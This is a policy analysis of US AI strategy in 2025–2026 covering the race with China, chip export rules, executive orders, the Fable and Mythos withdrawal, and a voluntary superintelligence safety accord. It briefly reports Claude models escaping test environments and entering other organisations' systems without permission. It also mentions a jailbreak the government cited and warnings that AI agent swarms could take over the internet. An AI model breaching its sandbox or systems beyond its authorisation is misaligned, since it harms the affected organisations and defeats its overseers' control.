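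The plan would, however, strengthen other tools that could help the government enforce a cap on training. To do so, the government would need to know where advanced chips are, how to test a model for dangerous abilities and what foreign laboratories are building, and the plan includes actions on all three. Most of this monitoring is directed abroad, and the testing of American models depends on their developers' cooperation. A later administration could use the same methods on American companies, but it would need new legal authority to compel them to cooperate.

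The plan's silence on superintelligence is weak evidence that the administration wants it. It is much stronger evidence about what would happen by default. Under the plan, the government would encourage an American company that came close to building superintelligence, and perhaps ask it to take a voluntary test.

### How later documents extended the aim

On November 24, 2025, Trump set a more ambitious goal with Executive Order 14363, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), which compares the effort to the Manhattan Project, the secret wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, rather than to the space race. The order directs the Energy Department to use its supercomputers to train AI models on the government's scientific data, and to create AI agents that test hypotheses and automate research. The department's announcement, *Energy Department Launches 'Genesis Mission' to Transform American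 Science and Innovation* (2025), gives the goal as doubling the productivity of American science.

Most of the Genesis Mission concerns applications in fields such as biotechnology, nuclear energy and semiconductors, so it is not a superintelligence project. But the order also promises "dramatic acceleration in AI development and utilization". The government builds AI systems itself under the mission, whereas under the Action Plan it mainly removes obstacles for private companies and buys what they make.

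The White House followed the Action Plan with its *National Security Strategy of the United States of America* (2025), released on December 4 according to Lawfare, a website on national security law. One of the strategy's five "core, vital" foreign policy interests is that American technology and standards, particularly in AI, biotechnology and quantum computing, "drive the world forward". The strategy also calls economic and technological preeminence "the surest way to deter and prevent a large-scale military conflict", a reason for primacy that the Action Plan had only hinted at.

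The strategy is in tension with the language of dominance. It rejects "the ill-fated concept of global domination for itself" and promises to work with allies to maintain balances of power. Posen and Ross treated primacy and a balance of power as rival strategies, but the administration appears to want both. It can pursue both if the United States keeps the best technology but stops running other countries' affairs. Even so, China would probably not regard "unchallenged" American dominance of AI as a balance of power.

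In July, the Action Plan promised not to interfere with states' rights to pass "prudent laws" that were not unduly restrictive, but it also threatened to withhold some funding from states. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, compared that threat to a moratorium on state AI laws that had already failed in Congress. A second attempt in Congress failed in November, according to DLA Piper's *New Executive Order aims to preempt state AI regulation* (2025), and on December 11 Trump issued an order on state AI laws without Congress.

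The order, number 14365, describes a "race with adversaries for supremacy". It directed the Justice Department to form a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list "onerous" ones. States with laws on that list would lose access to part of their federal broadband money. Trump also asked for a draft federal law to override state rules, with exceptions for child safety, data centre infrastructure and states' own use of AI. The named exceptions do not include laws against catastrophic risk, though officials may add more exceptions.

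The wording of the policy changed as well. In January 2025 the policy was to sustain American AI dominance in order to promote human flourishing, competitiveness and security. An official could at least argue from this wording that dominance which endangered human flourishing had defeated its purpose. The December order drops the purpose and gives only a method, sustaining dominance "through a minimally burdensome national policy framework". This makes a ceiling on AI capabilities harder to justify, since a ban on building the most capable systems would heavily burden the companies trying to build them.

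In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which covers AI in national security, set the goal of a "decisive and enduring AI advantage against any and all adversaries". It goes further on control than the Action Plan did. All AI that the military and intelligence agencies adopt must be "steerable, and controllable", and it defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. Contracts must ensure that no company can disable an AI system the armed forces depend on. Van Beek had wanted an off-switch in case AI escaped human control, but the memorandum mainly addresses who can turn a system off. It applies to AI the government uses, so a company could train an uncontrollable system without violating it.

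### The three questions applied to the plan

The Action Plan does not cap AI capabilities or delay their development. Its only supervision of frontier models is through tests that developers can refuse.

The plan contains no limit, temporary or permanent. "Maintain" in 2025 and "enduring" in 2026 both describe a lead that the United States means to keep indefinitely, and a permanent limit would eventually let others catch up.

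The third question is whether the policy depends on China. The plan justifies speed by pointing to competitors, so a rival's progress is a reason to go faster. But a rival's restraint would not necessarily be a reason to slow down, and the plan gives agencies no instructions for that case.

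## What would count as winning the AI race?

American officials and their advisers use "winning" in at least three senses. The first is reaching a finish line before anyone else, such as building superintelligence, and being safe from then on. The second is market share, with most of the world running on American chips and models. In the third, the United States is winning only while it stays ahead, so it has to keep its lead forever. Trump's slogan "whoever wins AI, wins" fits all three.

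A permanent ceiling on AI capability would forbid anyone to reach superintelligence, could leave market share intact, and would take away the means of staying ahead. Washington's willingness to accept one therefore depends partly on which of these aims it is pursuing, and its decisions on selling AI chips to China are the best available evidence of that.

### A finish line

The idea that the AI race has a finish line took hold in Washington under President Biden. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, several of his officials came to fear that AGI was near, that it would arrive suddenly, and that the first country to have it would gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a dominance no rival could overturn. In 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to get to AGI first (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, *Against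 racing to AGI*, 2025).

The argument depends on AI speeding up its own development. Once AI systems can do the work of AI researchers, a company can run many copies of them to design better systems, which can then design even better ones. A country that starts this process a few months before its rival could end up with technology years ahead. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes some analysts' fear that the leader might then neutralise the rival's nuclear deterrent, either by finding its submarines and mobile missile launchers or by building a missile defence that stops every missile.

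Someone who believes this can accept a pause more easily than a permanent ceiling, which would mean giving up on winning. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States could "cash in" part of a "healthy lead" for extra time to work on safety. But that time would come just before the United States built superintelligence, and it would still go on to build it. As Rendall and colleagues point out, his plan assumed that China would not start a war to stop that from happening.

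Governments that believe the race has a finish line will find any voluntary limit frightening, because a rival that broke the limit could win for good. An essay for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, calls the result a "suicide region", in which both governments know the technology is unsafe but each fears the other's success more.

The AI race probably has no finish line. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, argues that there is no set threshold at which arriving a week before China would make the United States supreme. The gap between the two countries' systems matters more, and China would probably keep its power if its systems stayed nearly as good. Another Lowy Institute essay predicts that Chinese laboratories would follow closely behind an American superintelligence, and notes that the United States could not keep its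 monopoly on the atomic bomb either. If they are right, arriving first is worth little unless the winner stays far ahead afterwards.

### Market share

The Trump administration's AI advisers have mostly rejected the idea that the race has a finish line. Transformer reports that Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser and former venture capitalist, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". In August 2025 David Sacks said that "Doomer narratives were wrong" and described five American companies competing at the frontier. Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) took his main point to be that a single model dominating all the others now looked far-fetched, though Sacks added that this could change.

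Sacks and Krishnan instead define winning by market share. Sacks told an audience in Pittsburgh that if American companies had, say, 80% of the AI market in five years, "it means we won", according to the Washington Examiner's *White House AI czar says US must outcompete China in technology innovation*. If the Chinese company Huawei had 80%, he said, something had gone very wrong. Krishnan said in September 2025 that "the metric is market share", counted across chips, models and applications, according to Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025).

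There is no agreed way to measure who is winning the AI race. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, quotes Sacks applying his 80% to "global compute", the world's computing power for AI. Krishnan suggested counting tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, but Axios noted that these would be hard to count inside China. The Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* gives a partial count from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many companies' models. In April 2026, four of the six most used models there were Chinese. But OpenRouter handles only 5–10% of the world's tokens and attracts start-ups more than large firms, according to the investment firm Activant Capital.

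Under a ceiling, American companies could still sell chips, cloud services and every model below the limit, and compete on price, reliability and security. A hospital in Brazil, for example, does not need a superintelligence to summarise patient records. If most of the world bought such products from American firms, the United States would still have won by Sacks's definition.

A ceiling could, however, hurt American companies commercially. They can charge more because their models are better, but under a ceiling cheaper Chinese models would eventually match them. Many Chinese models are also open-weight, so customers can run them on their own machines. American firms could then be selling much the same product as rivals with lower prices. A ceiling might also reduce demand for the chips used to train ever larger models, although running existing models takes chips too. The United States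 could still keep its market share, but it would have to win customers by means other than having the smartest model.

Sacks and Krishnan do not always describe winning in terms of market share. According to the trade publication CIO Dive, Sacks listed three elements of winning, the first of which was to "out innovate the competition". Broadband Breakfast's *Trump AI Advisor Touts Plan to Secure U.S. Leadership* (2025) reports that Krishnan talked of "an insurmountable lead" the day before he spoke to Axios. He may have meant a lead in sales, but the phrase is closer to the language of the administration's formal documents.

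### A lead with no end

Those documents, from the Action Plan to the June 2026 security memorandum, mostly describe winning as staying ahead. Under that description, no American president could announce that the country had won and could stop competing.

A permanent ceiling conflicts less directly with this aim than with the finish line. The United States could still be ahead on the day of signing, but Chinese companies could catch up afterwards. A pause would also let them catch up while it lasted, and the Americans could then resume development with a smaller lead.

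A ceiling on what models can do would not equalise control of the infrastructure beneath them, including data centres, cloud services and undersea cables, so the United States could still lead there. A commentary in Fortune (2026) argued that the country will stay dominant as long as it controls this infrastructure. An official who measured the American lead by infrastructure would lose much less by accepting a ceiling than one who measured it only by the best model.

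### Chip exports as a test

Nvidia, an American company, designs the leading chips for training and running AI models. Someone who thinks the AI race has a finish line would sell China none of them, since any useful chip might help it finish first. Someone who measures winning by market share would sell China as many as possible, to keep Chinese developers dependent on American hardware and deprive Huawei of customers. An official trying to preserve America's lead would sell China older chips and withhold the best.

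The United States had restricted China's access to advanced chips since October 2022. Under Trump the policy changed direction several times:

- **April 2025:** The administration halted AI chip exports to China, according to Becher, in *A Guide to How America Controls Nvidia Chip Exports to China*. This stopped sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had made for the Chinese market.
- **May 2025:** The Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce a Biden rule limiting chip sales to most of the world, as the law firm Hogan Lovells recounts. Sacks had attacked that rule for restricting the spread of American technology.
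- **July 2025:** The administration told Nvidia it could sell the H20 to China after all. It later demanded a cut of the revenue. Beijing soon barred Chinese firms from buying the chip, according to reports cited by the Malay Mail (2025).
- **December 2025:** Trump allowed sales of the much stronger H200 to "approved customers" in exchange for a 25% surcharge, as Bloomberg's *Nvidia Wins Trump's Approval to Sell H200 AI Chips in China* (2025) reported. The H200 has roughly six times the performance of the H20, according to Tom's Hardware. Nvidia's best chips, the Blackwell series and the coming Rubin series, remained off limits.
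- **January 2026:** The Commerce Department issued the formal terms. Officials would consider licences case by case instead of presuming refusal, independent testers in the United States would check the chips before shipment, and Nvidia would have to certify that American buyers had enough supply (TechBriefly (2026) describes the rules).
- **May 31, 2026:** The department's export control bureau confirmed in guidance that companies with headquarters in China needed a licence for advanced chips wherever they operated. The guidance, from BIS (2026), left existing data centres free to keep using the chips they had.
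- **November 16, 2026:** The Commerce Department tightened the controls again, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen.

Few H200s arrived in China between the January terms and the November rule. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the responsible official, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached the mainland and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). China was rationing imports to favour its own chipmakers. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported that Kessler had pressed his staff to approve sales faster, so American reluctance does not explain the low number. The first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent went through in August, but most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case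 import licenses*).

The November rule mainly targeted data centres outside China, where Chinese companies had been renting computing power to train models. AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips as Trump heads to Asia* (2026), a Reuters report, gives the main terms. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia or Brazil, unless an American company runs the data centre. Foreign data centres that supply a lot of computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence or risk losing access to American chips. The rule exempts systems used by online retailers and social media companies. The exemption's value will depend on how officials treat a company like Alibaba, which is both an online retailer and a leading AI developer. The rule also finally repealed Biden's global restrictions.

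The day after the rule came out, Nvidia's acting chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company would stop selling the H200 in China, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Jensen Huang, who had arranged the H200 deal with Trump and called giving up the Chinese market "a disservice to our country", had resigned on November 12 after a scandal involving Megaspeed, a Singapore-based Nvidia partner under scrutiny for possibly diverting chips to China. Megaspeed says it complies with export law. American approval for H200 sales still stood, according to the headline of Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). The new rule took effect on November 19, the day Trump and Xi met, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). The meeting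 did not resolve the chip dispute, as Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

No single meaning of winning explains all of this, but reaching superintelligence first explains the least. A government that expected the first country to get there to rule the world would not have allowed sales of the H200 to its rival in return for a 25% fee. Market share explains the sales better, although the fee is odd because, as Axios noted, it took money from the American companies that were supposed to win.

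The administration limited chip sales to China to protect America's lead. Bloomberg's *Trump's Nvidia H200 Reprieve Spurred by Huawei's AI Gains* (2025) reports that Trump's advisers considered everything from exporting no chips to flooding China with all of them and overwhelming Huawei. Trump chose the H200 after concluding that it carried less risk because Huawei already offered systems with comparable performance, so he justified even this sale by its effect on the lead. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the Commerce Department said its new rule would make it harder for companies from "countries of concern" to use American chips "to train advanced SI models". The rule gives up some sales to protect the lead, while repealing Biden's restrictions was meant to gain market share in the rest of the world.

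So the administration has generally sought market share up to the point where it believed sales would end the United States' lead over China. That makes a ceiling less likely, since a ceiling would interfere less with market share than with the administration's other aims. The evidence is not very strong, however. Officials have disagreed about where the point lies, and the Commerce Department made the unusual announcement that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the department's own rule. Trump described the dispute as one between an adviser who "wants to be friendly with China" and one who wants "a blowup", and called both views acceptable. According to AsiaOne, he has also threatened or imposed technology restrictions before earlier meetings with Beijing, so some of these decisions may have been bargaining moves and may not show what the administration means by winning.

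### Is there a race at all?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI governance, argues that the story of an American race with China for global dominance began as a fiction and largely remains one. "A race needs at least two competitors trying to win", he writes in a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025). He finds the stronger versions of the story almost exclusively in the West, and he thinks the actual race to AGI is mainly between American companies.

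One of his co-authors set out the supporting evidence in Transformer. China's AI+ Initiative, its most comprehensive national plan for AI, does not mention AGI or superintelligence and concentrates on spreading AI through industry. China's March 2026 five-year plan says only that the country will "explore development paths" for general AI. Beijing has not pooled the country's computing power, as a state-led push for AGI would require. The article also reports that in 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in government money to keep up. One official concluded that this was a sales pitch.

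Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the story dangerous because it could be self-fulfilling. If Chinese leaders conclude that the United States is racing for dominance, they have a reason to race too, which would create the competitor American hawks described. There is some sign of this already. Samm Sacks, of the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the Action Plan came out. A Chinese participant told her that its opening line about a race for "global dominance" made life very hard for people in China arguing for safety measures.

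Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, disputes a different premise, that one country can win and take everything. In January 2025 he predicted a tie, because no company has a technical advantage that others can't soon copy. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3, and Marcus's *China has all but caught up* judged the model largely on a par with the best American ones. Of the seven responses he considers, Marcus favours giving up the attempt to win and instead pursuing a shared international effort modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory, with AI as a public good.

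That would remove a motive for racing but would not limit how capable AI becomes. Marcus would also require developers to share their models' weights with accredited scientists, which could spread the ability to build on the most advanced systems. His argument does undercut the ideas that the race has a finish line and that a lead can be permanent. If rivals can always catch up, the United States would give up less than it thinks by accepting a limit on AI capability.

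Defenders of the doctrine reply that the competition is real whatever Beijing calls it. China announced in 2017 that it meant to become a world leader in AI by 2030, and the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba's AI business have said they want to build AGI. An analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) cites research showing that China's military is seeking Nvidia chips. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) reports that when Kimi K3 became the first Chinese model to top a leaderboard for web programming, Sacks called it "concerning" and warned that the United States was in danger of losing.

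This answers part of the criticism well. Ó hÉigeartaigh's evidence is mostly about whether China is trying to reach AGI first, and Krishnan doesn't think the contest is about that either. Even if China wanted only cheap, useful AI in every factory, it could still take customers from American firms and close the gap in models. But while the reply supports keeping up with China's actual efforts, it does not show that China would build superintelligence if the United States didn't, which is the fear that makes a ceiling look reckless.

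### How large is the lead?

Estimates of the American lead have shrunk. The Asia Society analysis puts the gap between the best models at two to three months in 2026, down from an earlier estimate of 12 to 14. In January 2026 Sacks estimated that the United States was about six months ahead in models, two years in chips and five years in chipmaking equipment, according to a podcast summary by Shortform. By July, Kimi K3 was beating American models on several benchmarks.

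These figures are rough. A leaderboard for building web pages tests one skill, and a model can lead there while trailing in science or long tasks. The comparisons also leave out unreleased models that each side is using internally, and a single new release can change the gap by months. The hardware estimates matter more in the long run, because a country with more and better chips can train larger models and run more copies of them.

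With a lead of a few months, the United States would in one sense give up less by accepting a ceiling, since it might soon lose that lead anyway. Sacks drew the opposite conclusion from Kimi K3, arguing that China was so close that the United States could not risk regulating AI heavily.

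## What restraint has Washington imposed or accepted at home in 2026?

The Trump administration interfered with American AI companies several times in 2026, even though it had a lead of only a few months to protect. In June it made one company withdraw its two strongest models worldwide. But the models were back within three weeks, and none of the year's measures limits how capable a model may become.

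### The June order on early access

Worry about hacking drove the first of these measures. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had built a model called Mythos that could find serious security flaws in software, and the company tightly restricted access to it. In May the White House drafted an executive order to give the government an early look at such models. Trump called off the signing on May 21, saying he did not want to "get in the way of that lead", according to the newsletter binarybreakaway's *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (2026).

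Trump signed a weaker version of the AI executive order on June 2. Earlier drafts set 90 days of early access, but the final text sets 30, and the delay in signing followed industry complaints about overregulation, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

Under Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether its model qualifies and, if it does, give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other "trusted partners". The developer and the government choose these partners together, and the partners get early access to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

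All of this is voluntary. The section that sets up the scheme ends by saying it does not authorise "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) pointed out that no company has to tell the government anything about its latest models.

The order also does not cover what happens before release. Dave Kasten, a policy analyst quoted in Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, considered the 30 days a reasonable compromise but noted that Anthropic had been using Mythos internally for about a month before the government knew of it. This gap is serious for anyone worried about superintelligence, because if AI systems speed up the design of better AI systems, they will do so inside the company, before any release.

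Officials fought over even this voluntary order. Transformer describes the signing as a victory for the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, over David Sacks, who had tried to kill the order. Dean Ball, the Action Plan's main drafter, called the order a mistake that was "clearly teeing up the infrastructure for a model licensing regime". California Insider reported that Senator Bernie Sanders welcomed Trump's admission that AI posed a real threat but said that a voluntary order "does almost nothing to protect Americans".

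The White House presented the order as consistent with American primacy. Its opening section promises to enhance "our global AI dominance", and the accompanying fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), says it will keep the United States the global leader in AI innovation. The order has no expiry date and does not depend on China's behaviour. It sets no caps and could delay a release by at most a month, and only if the developer agrees.

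### The forced withdrawal of Fable and Mythos

Ten days later, on June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department barring all foreign nationals from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, even those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. Fable was a limited version of Mythos that Anthropic had released to the public that week. The company switched both models off for every customer to comply, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The Associated Press (2026) called this the government's most significant step so far to restrict access to the most advanced models.

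The legal instrument was an "is-informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the use of such a letter to control AI models and access to them unprecedented.

Anthropic believed that the government was reacting to a jailbreak, a trick for getting round a model's safeguards. According to Anthropic, officials offered only verbal evidence of one narrow technique, which amounted to asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic said the flaws it found were minor and already known, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could find them without any trick. The company argued that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls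 Directive"*, the government has not published the letter, so outsiders cannot judge whether the danger was as slight as Anthropic claimed.

The Commerce Department allowed release to specific trusted partners and then ended the directive on June 30, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls*. Anthropic restored both models the next day.

The government could do this so soon after Trump had disclaimed licensing because his disclaimer applied only to the section it appeared in and left other laws alone. It used export law because Congress has never passed an AI safety law, as Garekar (2026) notes in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. Export law governs what foreigners can get, so on paper an American could have gone on using a model that the government considered unsafe. That fits Vance's speech in Paris, which treated a powerful technology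 as dangerous only in the wrong hands.

Still, the episode is the best evidence from 2026 that the administration will sometimes give up part of the American advantage for safety. It kept two of the country's best models off the market for almost three weeks, and it had the power to do so within hours. A government enforcing a permanent ceiling would need that kind of power over training as well as finished products.

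The withdrawal also changed what "voluntary" meant, since a company that has watched a competitor lose two products overnight may well treat an official request as an order. OpenAI later limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argued that the United States now had a licensing system in practice. The Information reported that in November the administration was still refusing to release information about how its testing framework worked.

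### "Pacing the Frontier"

On July 28, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published "Pacing the Frontier", a letter to the government. It had 1,134 signatures at its launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and more than 1,200 a day later. Fortune (2026) reported that the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

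The signatories' one request was that the United States support international work on the technical means and rules for controlling the speed of automated AI development, in which AI systems largely carry out AI research themselves. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who endorsed the letter in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, stressed that it asked for preparations and did not yet call for a slowdown.

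They turned to the government because of a familiar problem in economics. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains that every company might prefer that all of them slow down, but a company that did so alone would lose customers and researchers to the others. An outside authority can solve this by binding all of them at once. The letter describes countries as under the same competitive pressure.

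The signatories wanted the ability to pause. Their request would not make a pause permanent, and an American government could build the tools for pacing development while still intending to reach superintelligence first. Those tools would also be useful to someone who wanted a ceiling, because pacing and a ceiling both require a way to find out what every major developer is training.

### The September confrontation

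The question became urgent on September 12, when Amodei published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". Garekar reported his warning that within six to 12 months AI might be able to coordinate swarms of autonomous agents capable of taking over the internet. Amodei wanted companies to slow down together and accept outside scrutiny, and democratic governments to coordinate safety standards. He also called for talks with "authoritarian powers" such as China. *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he asked for an antitrust waiver so that competitors could coordinate on safety. Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company regardless of what others did.

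His main rivals agreed with him. Sam Altman said OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitments, and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, backed the call the same day. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported it too, and Microsoft's Satya Nadella indicated agreement. Altman also said he would not take OpenAI public until at least 2027 because of safety concerns, according to NPR's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026).

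Reporters put the idea to Trump the next day at his golf resort in Doonbeg, Ireland. He replied that the United States was leading China and that "frankly, I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins". He said "we can put guardrails", but blamed the warnings on "negative forces", whom he did not identify, for "bringing up things that won't happen". *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reports that he also suggested winning would itself help to deal with the risks.

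Trump went further over the following days. In a phone call with Nvidia's Jensen Huang during a conference, he called the warnings "a hoax" and said that robots were not going to take over the world. He asked on social media when the leaders of any industry had called for regulation that could bankrupt them. He wrote that the only safeguard the country needed was a "strong and smart (high IQ) president".

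Sacks, who by then co-chaired the president's council of science advisers, told the companies that "the easiest way not to build superintelligence" was for them "to agree not to build it". He supported their decision to be responsible if their unreleased models frightened them, but told them to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He suspected that they wanted to slow down partly to protect themselves, since a company whose model enabled a damaging cyberattack would face enormous liability claims. Rules that the current leaders had helped to write also looked to him like "regulatory capture", in which an industry bends regulation to its own advantage, here by burdening newer competitors.

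Trump and Sacks made nearly opposite accusations. Trump thought the rules would ruin the companies, so the companies could not really want them, while Sacks thought the companies wanted the rules because they would entrench them. Neither accusation refutes the explanation in the July letter, that a company might honestly want a rule binding everybody because it cannot slow down alone.

Sacks was right that no law requires a company to build superintelligence. But his advice is harder for companies to follow together, because American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, which is why Amodei had asked for a waiver. It also would not stop any company, American or Chinese, that preferred to continue.

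Sacks, one of the main architects of the primacy doctrine, told American companies in his reply that they were free to forgo superintelligence, so he evidently did not regard building it as a national duty. But he was talking about private decisions that any company could quickly reverse. He did not say how the government would react if every leading American laboratory chose to forgo superintelligence and the Chinese ones did not, and two months earlier a single strong Chinese model had alarmed him.

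House Speaker Mike Johnson wanted "some guardrails" but opposed a moratorium because "China will overlap us". Amodei had proposed a slowdown, never a permanent ceiling, so Trump and Johnson were rejecting the milder of the two. But they were rejecting a slowdown that the United States would begin first, and neither said whether he would support one that China had already agreed to join.

Some of Amodei's critics wanted more regulation. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that a commercial race makes serious harm more likely but observed that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to go public. He shared Sacks's distrust of the company but, unlike Sacks, concluded that the industry should not be left to regulate itself.

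### The White House accord

Two weeks later Trump chose self-regulation. On September 29, the day he renamed AI, he and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Amodei, Musk, Huang, Sundar Pichai of Google and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta signed, with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, in Altman's place. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control that it asks of companies training and deploying frontier models:

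1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training as well as after release. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and companies should make sure that their models do not break into computer systems.
2. A team inside the company checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
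4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees the whole arrangement and receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors.

The instruction about breaking into systems was a response to recent incidents disclosed by AI companies. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta had disclosed their own incidents.

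The accord goes further than the June order in one respect, because its controls begin during training, when a dangerous ability would first appear. But it sets no capability level at which a company should stop, and it creates no legal duty, though its text says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations. Trump called it "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei told reporters it was "a start", while Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" thanks to Trump's leadership.

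Trump also said he was considering a 10-person board to police AI safety, The Straits Times reported in *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Gold's *White House's AI task force gets to work* (2026) reports that a government task force, the Super Intelligence Force, adopted its charter in October. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force.

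The accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the task force met the signatories. Each company agreed to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by December 31. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards in place and will "aim to" have its board committee meet to review compliance, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The promises remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. A company could therefore meet the December deadline for hiring an auditor before any audit begins.

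### Amodei's November proposals

Amodei had already asked for more in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published at the end of November. He outlined a federal law requiring frontier companies to assess their models' risks, submit to outside testing and admit evaluators to their offices. The government could block a training run it judged too risky. After developing a much stronger model, a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one.

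The wait is aimed at the process in which AI speeds up its own development. It would give people time to study a new model before that model's work shaped a successor that might be harder to understand. If, hypothetically, a company made such a leap every six months, a 90-day wait after each of four leaps would add about a year of delay. That could be a great deal of time for safety research, but the company would still make all four leaps.

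The power to block training comes closer to a cap, because an official could use it to stop a particular system from being built. Whether it amounted to a cap would depend on how often officials blocked training and whether they later allowed it. Amodei opposes a general pause.

He paired the proposals with restraint at Anthropic. The company put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks and, as an experiment, will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for AI capabilities research. The effect is probably small. In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used a model to estimate that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

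*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the proposals were coolly received outside Anthropic. *AI leaders beg* (Axios, 2026) reports that Sacks repeated his charge of "regulatory capture". Like Vance's similar complaint in Paris, the charge is more convincing against mandatory paperwork than against the waiting period, which would most disadvantage whichever company had just pulled ahead, quite possibly Anthropic.

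### The request to pause cryptography research

In early December, The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps payments, messages and state secrets private. A small team coordinating with the agency would do any further work. The companies' AI systems had been finding weaknesses in encryption methods, and the companies had told the government about them.

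The companies replied on December 5 in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), but announced no pause. They said that the findings posed no immediate threat to the public, that they had restricted access to them, and that they were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping anyone develop new attacks. Two days earlier, the task force and the companies had also said the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat".

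Unlike the June measures, this request concerned research itself, so it is the closest Washington came in 2026 to asking a company not to find something out. But it covered only one field, and the small team was to continue its work. Washington seems to have wanted to control who learned of the weaknesses. The NSA breaks codes as well as protecting them, and Transformer mentions reports that the agency was already using Mythos for offensive cyber operations.

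The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026) argues for careful disclosure but against slowing the research. She wrote that nobody can assume discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories. If researchers elsewhere find the same flaws, a pause at two American companies only delays the repairs. Opponents of a one-sided limit on AI make much the same argument, but it is stronger for encryption, where known flaws can be fixed, than for superintelligence, which nobody yet knows how to make safe.

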